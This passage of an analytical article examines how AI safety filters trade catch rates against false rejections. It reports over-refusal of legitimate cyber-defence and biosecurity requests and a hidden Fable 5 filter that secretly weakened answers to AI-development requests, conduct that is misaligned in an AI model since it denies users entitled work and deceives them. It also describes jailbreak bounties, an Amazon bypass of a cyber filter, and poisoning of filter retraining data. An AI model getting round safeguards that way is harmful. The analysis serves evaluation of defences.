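| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5 |

The intervals are not from the paper and are based on a Poisson model of the number of jailbreaks, the usual model for rare, independent events.

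All four systems rejected less than 0.1% of production traffic. Anthropic based its thresholds on real conversations, unlike Tehabsim and colleagues' first thresholds. This probably helped keep rejections low, but Claude's users may also ask about dangerous subjects less often than WildChat's do.

The biggest improvement is in computing power, with the newest system needing about a thirtieth as much as the oldest. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about the paper, reports that the newest system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

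The newest system's rejection rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic that the rebuilt first-generation system rejected. Anthropic's post reports a larger drop, 87%, because it starts from a rate of 0.38%. That rate came from the sample of 5,000 conversations and from a filter with a different constitution guarding an older model. But the newest system rejects 12 to 14 more requests per 100,000 than the two systems before it.

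The table can't show whether attacks on a system make it reject more harmless requests. The thresholds stayed where Anthropic had set them, and the red-teamers worked through separate access, so their queries presumably don't count towards the production figures. The table does show that Anthropic could respond to successful jailbreaks by redesigning the filter, and that the redesigned filters rejected fewer requests than the original. An operator who lowered the threshold instead would probably have seen more rejections.

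### What 0.05% leaves out

Anthropic's post describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of all queries that the system refused, including those that broke the rules, so it is an upper limit on the false-rejection rate. If 0.03% of traffic broke the rules and the filter caught 95% of it, correct rejections would make up more than half of the 0.05%, leaving a false-rejection rate of about 0.02%. Finding the true rate would require a review of the rejected requests, which neither the paper nor the post reports.

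Even at the 0.05% limit, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day has only a 2.5% chance of at least one false rejection that day, assuming each request's risk is independent. For the example filter in the opening section, the chance is 18%.

But the risk depends on the subject. The filters look for dangerous biology and chemistry, so harmless questions about those fields are the most likely to be rejected. If, hypothetically, such questions made up 0.5% of traffic and accounted for every rejection, the filter would reject one in ten of them, and the average would still be 0.05%. The evidence suggests that scientific questions are affected more. In the 2025 system, refusals rose more for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although in the final system a flag from the probe only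 triggers a second check. They don't publish a refusal rate for scientists in production.

The measurements also cover short periods. The paper's appendix covers the first week after deployment for all four systems, and the main text covers a month of "shadow deployment" for the newest, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the filter normally scores live traffic without acting on it. If that was the case here, flagged users still got their answers and had no reason to try again. When a filter rejects requests, attackers who keep trying add to the number of rejections, as do scientists who keep rephrasing an honest question.

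### Is the newest system harder to break?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the newest system is the most robust of the four because it has the lowest rate of jailbreaks per query. This is hard to establish from a single jailbreak. The interval for the newest system is 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which overlaps most of the interval for the oldest.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in the oldest system and 1 in the newest. If both systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time.

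The evidence is better for the general idea of reading the request and the answer together, which all three later systems do. Red-teamers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries to those three systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest system. If the later systems were no better, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour a little under 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the jailbreaks were discovered independently. The evidence is weaker if one person submitted several versions of the same trick.

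The conditions of the test changed as well:

- The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the filter matters far more than the model behind it, but some of the models may also have been better at refusing.
- For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones for practice, along with the marking schemes. That should have made the attackers' work easier.
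- Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions. A jailbreak that answers six of eight still counts as high-risk, but people had less reason to look for one or report it.
- The query counts include only people who had more than 5% of their queries rejected, to leave out anyone using the free access for other things. This makes the denominator depend on the filter under test, and it would exclude an attacker skilled enough to avoid most rejections.

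Cunningham and colleagues also cite how long red-teamers took to find high-risk jailbreaks. The newest system had the longest minimum time of the four, at 30 hours, but red-teamers found only one such jailbreak in it. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average for the two-stage system was 33 hours, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

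The reliability of a jailbreak count also depends on who did the red-teaming. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. No one has reported a universal jailbreak for the newest system, but it was red-teamed for 1,736 hours, compared with the roughly 3,700 hours that participants spent on the public demonstration in 2025.

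### Retraining after a new attack

Attackers have unlimited time to study a filter that never changes. The main alternative is to retrain the filter whenever a new jailbreak appears, but each retraining could in principle make it reject more harmless requests.

The method that Peng and colleagues found most effective in 2024 needs only one example of each new type of attack. A language model writes up to a thousand variants of the example, and the operator retrains the filter on these and an equal number of harmless WildChat queries. The operator then resets the threshold so that the filter rejects harmless queries at the same rate as before, a fixed limit like Anthropic's. The average attack success rate fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with a thousand per attack type.

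Refusals of new harmless queries still rose slightly, perhaps because Peng and colleagues had reset the threshold on the same queries they trained on. They also warn that this approach suits failures that do little harm individually, because the operator can respond only after an attack has worked. For weapons, where one detailed answer might do serious harm, it can only supplement a filter that is already strong.

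A more recent paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs two of the researchers, updates the filter it sells to businesses. When something gets past the filter, Sangfor's security team confirms the problem and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones are innocent requests written in the same style if the threat is a new disguise, or legitimate questions on the same topic if it is a new harmful topic. Retraining takes 16 to 24 hours in total. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over.

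On each new threat, the filter tended either to reject too many harmless requests or to miss too many harmful ones. When attackers began hiding requests in role-play, the existing filter caught nearly all of them, but only because it also rejected two thirds of harmless role-play. It let through most harmful requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing the training examples. "Hard" examples are those that the old filter got wrong or was unsure about.

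| Filter | Role-play: caught | Role-play: harmless rejected | Gambling: caught | Gambling: harmless rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 97.4% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Retrained on hard examples only | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Retrained on all 4,000 examples | 97.6% | 1.4% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Retrained on hard examples and a selection of easy ones | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 1.5% |

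In both cases, retraining made the filter reject far fewer harmless requests, so a new defence need not make a filter worse for legitimate users. Before the update, the filter was already rejecting some innocent role-play because it resembled an attack, and retraining on paired examples helped it distinguish the two. The choice of examples still matters. On gambling, the filter retrained only on hard examples rejected almost six times as many harmless requests as the one retrained on both hard examples and a selection of easy ones.

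These percentages come from test sets about the new threats, so they are weak evidence about the rest of Sangfor's traffic. The filter's F1 score on XSTest rose from 79.7 to 82.7 over six rounds of retraining, which suggests that it didn't become worse at judging alarming but harmless prompts. But F1 combines precision with the catch rate, so it can improve while false rejections increase. Ming and colleagues don't report what share of customers' ordinary requests the filter rejected before and after the six rounds, which would show directly whether false rejections increased.

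Retraining also gives attackers a new target. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a filter retrained with Peng and colleagues' method rejected almost no harmless academic questions. They also found that an attacker who could influence the retraining data could make the filter reject nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind. They say Anthropic's production safeguards use the same method. Sangfor has a person confirm every new threat before retraining begins, and Ming and colleagues say they accept the delay partly because this check makes the process harder to manipulate.

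## Claude Fable 5: filters tightened and loosened in public use

Anthropic set the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers to reject very few ordinary conversations. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it chose filters that it expected to reject many legitimate requests. Over the next three months, it tightened and loosened these filters while the public was using the model, and explained most of the changes in blog posts.

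| Date (2026) | Change | Likely effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad filters, one of them hidden | Many false rejections in biology and cybersecurity |
| 11 June | Anthropic says it will make the hidden filter visible | More false rejections, by Anthropic's own forecast |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model | No access for anyone |
| 1 July | Return with a stricter cyber filter | More false rejections in coding and debugging |
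| 6 August | New biology filter | Far fewer false rejections of everyday health questions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cyber filter | Fewer interruptions for programmers |
| 24 September | Anthropic charges for some rejected requests | A false rejection can now cost money |

### Broad filters at launch

Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

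The biology filter sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, whether or not they were dangerous. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so someone who asked about a blood test probably still got a decent answer. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the strictness as a "safety margin". Anthropic set the filters to reject some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly effective jailbreak doesn't unlock anything dangerous.

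Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and a request is dangerous if its correct score is above 70. With the threshold at 70, a jailbreak that lowers a dangerous request's score from 80 to 65 gets through. With the threshold at 40, the filter still stops that request, and a jailbreak would have to lower its score by at least 40 points to get through. But the lower threshold also makes the filter reject every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

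Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model because it reasoned that a model this good at hacking would attract more determined attackers. The public had not yet had a chance to attack the model, so the extra false rejections were partly a response to adversarial pressure that Anthropic expected.

Most of the evidence that the launch filters stopped attacks comes from Anthropic, though some of the testers were outsiders. One outside partner tried single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

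Anthropic also tested Fable 5 against a persistent automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start again whenever a filter stopped it. The company reports that Fable 5 resisted better than its earlier public models, on tasks it describes as mostly simple.

### A hidden filter becomes visible

Fable 5 also had a filter that users couldn't see. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card, and a post by the developer Jonathon Ready drew attention to it. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

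The filter flagged requests aimed at developing leading language models, such as requests to design the chips that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic weakened the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

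The average is tiny, but the effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, 30% of their requests got a weakened answer; if they sent 1%, 3% did. The 0.03% figure also doesn't measure how many of the flagged requests were really aimed at building a rival model.

Willison objected to a model that secretly corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. The online essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between developing leading models and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. It adds that Anthropic's filters had a record of flagging too much.

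Such mistakes do more harm when the filter is hidden. A researcher who sees a rejection can reword the question or try another model, but one who gets a subtly bad answer may build on it. A hidden filter can also do some harm to people it never flags, because those who work on topics close to the filtered ones can't tell whether a poor answer is an ordinary error.

In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic defends the filter, saying that it stops foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. It also defends keeping the filter hidden, saying that this makes it harder to probe and work around, so it can have a much narrower target.

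By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the filter visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity. Willison's second post, named after WIRED's article, quotes Anthropic as saying that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters against new threats.

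The argument that making a filter visible reduces its precision is plausible. When a filter displays a notice, attackers can see immediately whether a wording worked and keep changing it until the notices stop. With a hidden filter, they can't easily distinguish a weakened answer from a mediocre one. A visible filter therefore has to catch disguised requests as well as obvious ones, and disguised requests are harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

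Still, Anthropic had accepted this drawback from the start in biology and cybersecurity, where it considered the possible harm catastrophic. Outsiders also had no good way to check its claim of very few false positives, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

Anthropic hasn't published a false-rejection rate for the filter before or after the change. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and would have missed the switch without the notice.

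By September, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed this filter among those with the lowest false-positive rates. So any lasting increase was probably small compared with the error rate of the cyber filter, which isn't on that list.

### One bypass, a suspension and a stricter filter

Fable 5 went offline just after the change began. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

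The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the cyber filter and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the researchers had entered the safety margin but hadn't reached anything that only a model like Fable 5 could do. Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison.

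Even so, Anthropic worked with the government on a stricter cyber filter, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says the new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often.

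Of all the changes to Fable 5's filters, this one links an attack most directly to false rejections. Anthropic names the bypass, describes the filter it trained in response, and admits that the filter also rejects legitimate requests. However, the 99% catch rate applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the filter catches variations on it or other attacks.

Sangfor's retraining reduced false rejections, while this update increased them. One likely reason is that legitimate and forbidden requests overlap more here. A programmer looking for a bug and an attacker looking for a vulnerability may ask the same question about the same code, so a filter has little basis for telling them apart. Anthropic also had less than three weeks, with its most capable public model offline, and may have accepted a less precise filter to avoid a longer delay.

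The suspension affected legitimate users far more than the stricter filter did, because for almost three weeks nobody could use Fable 5 for anything. However, a government order caused the suspension, not a filter.

If a provider tightened its filters after every bypass, false rejections could increase each time. Anthropic is therefore working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale Anthropic proposes rates a jailbreak by how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A provider using such a scale might have left the filter unchanged, but with export controls in force, Anthropic probably had little choice but to tighten it.

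### Looser filters in August and September

Anthropic loosened the biology filter on 6 August, according to the help page. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published the next day, reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution, the rules from which the company generates training examples, and described harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still "generally" flagged harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

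The new filter mainly helped people who asked about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The announcement gives no catch rate, and one can't be calculated from the 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose the old filter flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 were harmful or dual-use. A new filter that flagged all 100 and only 50 of the harmless ones would cut fallbacks by 85%. A filter that missed 30 of the 100 and flagged 80 harmless ones would cut them by the same amount.

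If the new filter caught everything in the test that Anthropic still wants to restrict, at least 85% of the old filter's biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic is now willing to answer. The old filter's precision under the new rules would then be at most 15%. That would be expected, because Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

However, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, describes the 85% as a drop in how often the filter triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If Anthropic measured that, total biology fallbacks probably fell by less than 85%, because most professional requests still fall back.

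Fable 5.1 also brought a narrower cyber filter. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. It also says in the announcement that the filter produces 60% fewer false positives. The two claims mean the same thing only if nearly all the interventions were mistakes, or if correct and mistaken interventions fell by the same proportion.

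Part of the drop comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. A programmer who asked Fable 5 in August to search code for vulnerabilities could trigger a fallback, as Anthropic intended, but Fable 5.1 allows the same request. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from this change and how much from better detection.

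Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed much of what it had trained the stricter filter to stop. This is consistent with its view that the bypass was minor, and suggests that some of the false rejections in July and August did little for safety. But attitudes to risk may have changed over the summer, so the later decision doesn't prove that the stricter filter was a mistake.

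### What happens after a request is flagged

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the filter may then flag it again if the original request is still there. According to the Anthropic help page, the filters also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback.

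Automatic fallback is on by default. Users can turn it off in the settings, but they can't turn off the filter. With fallback off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

Developers who use Fable 5 through the API, by contrast, get a refusal by default. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that the refusal includes the category of the filter that triggered it and that developers can set up a fallback instead.

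Once a request has fallen back to the weaker model, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. If the filter wrongly flags the fifth of twenty messages, the weaker model may answer sixteen of them. A count of flagged requests would then greatly understate how often users got the weaker model.

Attacks could also turn fallbacks into refusals for a developer's legitimate customers. Anthropic limits how many requests each developer can send to each model, and fallback attempts count towards the weaker model's limit. If hostile users trigger enough fallbacks to reach that limit, the next customer whose harmless request is flagged would get a refusal instead of the weaker model's answer. Anthropic warns that fallbacks "degrade to refusals under load", but it doesn't mention attackers as a cause or give figures.

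### Why the reported rates differ so much

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% looks low compared with outside testers' figures. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters refused some test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. These organisations included Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which compare AI models.

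| Who or what | What the rate counts | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Benchmark tasks that fell back | About 8% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly all |
| ProgramBench, a programming benchmark | Tasks that fell back | 100% |

These figures are consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of sessions involve biology or cybersecurity and 95% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then 0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 4.8%, still under 5%, even though a biologist would face a fallback in almost every session.

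Artificial Analysis probably found a higher rate than Anthropic because benchmarks contain more difficult science and programming than ordinary use. Benchmark tasks can also involve many steps, and a filter can flag any of them. In the tests Anthropic published with Fable 5.1, filters intervened on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. Fable 5 also triggered interventions on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows.

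Testers may also have recorded the same filter decision in different ways. By default, the API returns a refusal for a flagged question, but testers can set up a fallback that sends the question to Opus 4.8 instead. A refused question usually gets no marks, while Opus 4.8 can still answer correctly. Testers who use fallbacks are therefore scoring answers from both models under Fable 5's name.

Rates per session are also hard to compare with rates per request, because Anthropic doesn't say how long a typical session was. If every request had the same independent risk of a fallback, a rate of 5% per session would mean a risk per request of about 0.5% for sessions of 10 requests and 0.05% for sessions of 100. The second value equals the share of production traffic that the newest Constitutional Classifier rejected. However, the risk in Fable 5 varied so much between subjects that equal risk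 is a poor assumption.

The launch figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false rejection. In a benchmark, no one intends any harm, so every rejected question is legitimate in that sense. But a benchmark can include questions that Anthropic deliberately restricts because a real attacker might ask them.

### Charging for rejected requests

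Anthropic also uses prices to deter attackers. In early June, it stopped charging API users for refusals that arrived before the model had written anything, according to the change log in its *Claude Platform*. These refusals didn't count towards request limits either, according to the June version of its *Refusals and fallback*. This was fair to users whose requests the filter flagged by mistake, but it also let attackers test one wording after another for free.

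Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals on 24 September if they concern biology, the development of leading language models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's current guide says the aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. All refusals now count towards the limits. Cyber refusals that arrive before any output are still free, which makes sense because Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in that field.

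Users pay for the input tokens in a request refused this way. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts of 500 tokens each pays $50. A biologist who submits 200,000 tokens of research papers pays $2 each time the filter wrongly flags her request, so 25 such mistakes cost as much as the attacker's 10,000 attempts. If she uses a fallback, she also pays for the weaker model's answer.

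The biologist would pay much less if Anthropic's servers had already stored the papers from an earlier request, and she should avoid repeated charges because the API sends later messages straight to the weaker model. The rule seems a weak deterrent to someone looking for a single jailbreak with short prompts. It probably matters more for distillation, where attackers may send huge numbers of requests through thousands of fake accounts. The limit on requests may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker with one account.

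Anthropic justifies the charges by saying it measures few false positives in the three categories. It refers to a low volume of false positives in its developer guide, but to low rates on its help page. A filter can have a low volume of false positives because few people ask about its subject, even if it wrongly flags a large share of their requests.

In the August post, Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the filter's scope, and it wants the filter to flag dual-use biology. When a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus triggers a fallback, Anthropic can therefore count the decision as correct. The filter can have a low false-positive rate by this definition and still frequently reject requests from professional biologists, who are now also billed for those rejections through the API.

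Charging doesn't change the false-rejection rate, but it makes some false rejections more expensive. So attacks can harm legitimate users even if the filter rejects no more of their requests than before.

### How far attacks explain the changes

Anthropic hasn't published the hostile share of Fable 5's traffic or a false-rejection rate for its filters over time, so outsiders can't check whether the two rose together. The session figure from launch is also a poor baseline because it came from early data published on the first day, and the public then had only three days with the model before the suspension.

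When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a different cyber filter and probably different users. Many subscribers could use it within their plans until 7 July but then had to buy credits, which may have increased the share of users who were professionals. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, and in September the main model changed as well. Anthropic did not update the session figure in its announcements from July to September.

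Anthropic's explanations are therefore the main evidence for what caused each change. They show that one attack led to more false rejections in July, but a single bypass followed by a government order is very different from a steady rise in attacks. Anthropic's warning about visible filters describes a plausible way for probing to increase false rejections, but gives no measurement of the effect.

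Fable 5's abilities probably explain much of its filters' initial strictness. Anthropic's treatment of later models supports this. Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but Opus 5.5 has a biology filter similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* attributes the difference to Opus 5.5's greater abilities and mentions no increase in attacks. A provider can therefore reject more legitimate requests simply because its newest model could do more damage.

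False rejections did not keep rising either. Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August and the cyber filter in September, though there is no sign that attackers had lost interest. In late September, Anthropic was still changing its prices to disrupt coordinated attacks. With more time, it could write more precise rules, train the filters on better examples and decide that some behaviour was safe to allow. The looser filters mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or code. Virologists and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, still had many of their requests sent to a weaker model.

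## Security and biology professionals whose work resembles an attack

Penetration testers, malware analysts and virologists make up a small share of an AI provider's users, so a filter can reject many of their requests and still have a very low average false-rejection rate.

Let s be such a group's share of legitimate requests, G the false-rejection rate within the group and E the rate for everyone else. The average is

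F = sG + (1 − s)E

Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifier rejected 0.05% of production traffic. If all of those rejections were mistakes and all fell on the group, and the group sends 1% of requests, its false rejection rate would be G = 0.05% / 1% = 5%. Assuming the risks are independent, a member who sends 50 requests a day would have a 92% chance of at least one false rejection that day, compared with 2.5% if the rejections were spread evenly across all traffic.

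Under these assumptions, the group's rate is at most 5%. If the filter also wrongly rejects 0.04% of everyone else's requests, the group's rate drops to about 1%. Neither the average nor a modest random sample can show which rate is closer to the truth. A sample of 5,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used for its 2025 filters, would include about 50 from the group and perhaps two or three of its rejections. Measuring the group's rate requires collecting requests from that group.

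### Students defending computer systems

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one request and one answer. Most of the researchers work on security at the company Scale AI. They treat every refusal as a mistake because the students had permission to do this work.

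| Requests | Share counted as refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These rates depend on how Campbell and colleagues labelled the answers. Their software searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and also counted vague or partial help as refusal. An answer that fully explains a piece of malware but calls it potentially malicious would therefore count as a refusal, which may well have inflated the figure for malware analysis.

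The zero for log analysis is also less striking than it looks, because the software put each request in the first category whose keywords it contained, and log analysis came last. If a question about logs mentioned a password or a break-in, it went into another category, so only the blandest questions were counted as log analysis.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. They found refusals in 35%, the software found refusals in 50%, and the software's labels matched theirs on 80%. Those numbers imply that 65 of the software's 100 refusals were real and that it missed 5 among the other 100 answers. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

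That doesn't follow, because the software flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so a sample in which it flagged half contains far more flagged answers than a random one would. If the sample's flagged and unflagged answers are typical of those in the full dataset, the corrected overall rate is 12.2% × 65% + 87.8% × 5%, or about 12.3%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the overall figure is probably about right, but the figure for any single task could be too high or too low.

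#### Attack vocabulary

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, because the paper describes the other requests as semantically equivalent when they are just the rest of the dataset.

The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the eleven words, and that those requests accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. About seven in eight refusals were therefore for requests that contained none of the words.

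A further test in the paper also suggests that single words matter less than the subject of a request. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only the attack words and any statements about permission scored 0.57, while one that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.83. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a blog post about the study, puts more weight on vocabulary than this result supports.

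#### Saying "I'm authorised"

Students sometimes said that they were on the defending team or had permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, compared with 11.6% of the others. One possible explanation is that people mention permission mainly when their request looks risky.

To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite the requests without the statement, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is some evidence that the statement provoked refusals. But they describe rewriting requests that a model had already refused, and they report no control in which they sent the same requests again. Since a model's answers vary between runs, some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try unchanged.

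The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for requests with both an attack word and a statement of permission. Judging from the percentages, this seems to be 5 refusals out of 10 requests, which is too small a sample to distinguish this rate from the 28.7% for requests with an attack word alone.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because people who write jailbreaks often make them falsely. If so, past attacks harm honest users through the model's training, even when no attack is under way. The study doesn't test this explanation.

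#### From refusals to filters

The study measures responses from the three main models, and most of the refusals are presumably the models' own, though the software would also have counted an apology from a provider's filter as a refusal. The overlap between professional work and attacks should cause problems for filters too, as the false rejections by Fable 5's cyber filter suggest.

All three models date from 2024, and newer models tend to refuse far fewer harmless requests, so the percentages don't apply to them. Claiming permission may also have a different effect in other systems, since an operator can train a filter to ignore such claims. The dataset contains no attackers, so it can't show whether Claude's higher refusal rate provided any extra protection.

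It is also unclear how much the refusals hurt the students. According to the blog post, models seemed somewhat more likely to help when a student described damage already under way, and a student can also rephrase a request. The paper's methods section mentions a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, which would have helped answer the question, but the results section doesn't include it. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, because an agent that gets a refusal while cleaning up a break-in may move on and leave the system exposed.

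### Screening proteins for toxins

Biologists' legitimate work can also resemble an attack. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built a filter for gene-editing plans and tested whether language models could do some of the screening. They asked three Claude models for a verdict on each of 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were toxins chosen as safe stand-ins for more dangerous ones and 362 were harmless.

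Two of the models often declined to give a verdict. Evaluators can either leave these refusals out of the score or count each one as a detection, on the grounds that a filter should block a sequence when it gets no answer.

| Model | Refused, toxins | Refused, harmless | Catch rate / false-rejection rate, refusals left out | Catch rate / false-rejection rate, refusals counted as detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
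| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.4% / 0% | 83.2% / 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 28.1% / 1.5% | 83.0% / 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0.3% | 0% / 0.3% |

Sonnet 5's catch rate for toxins depends on whether refusals count as detections. The model refused 399 of the 482 toxins and flagged 2 of the 83 it judged. Its catch rate is 2/83, or 2.4%, if refusals are left out, and (399 + 2)/482, or 83.2%, if they are counted. Counting them also turns the 136 harmless sequences that Sonnet refused into false rejections.

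Ali and colleagues argue that a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a toxin. Still, Opus 4.8 refused toxins more than eleven times as often as harmless proteins, so its refusals are some evidence that a sequence is a toxin. But they would make a poor filter, because if 1% of the sequences were toxins, only about 2% of Sonnet's rejections and 10% of Opus's would be correct. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing and approved all 482 toxins. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one containing letter codes that it wrongly took to be invalid.

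A biosecurity team's job is to screen sequences, so its requests are legitimate whether or not the protein turns out to be toxic, and even "correct" refusals are a problem. If all 844 requests are counted as legitimate, Sonnet refused 535 of them (63%) and Opus refused 46%.

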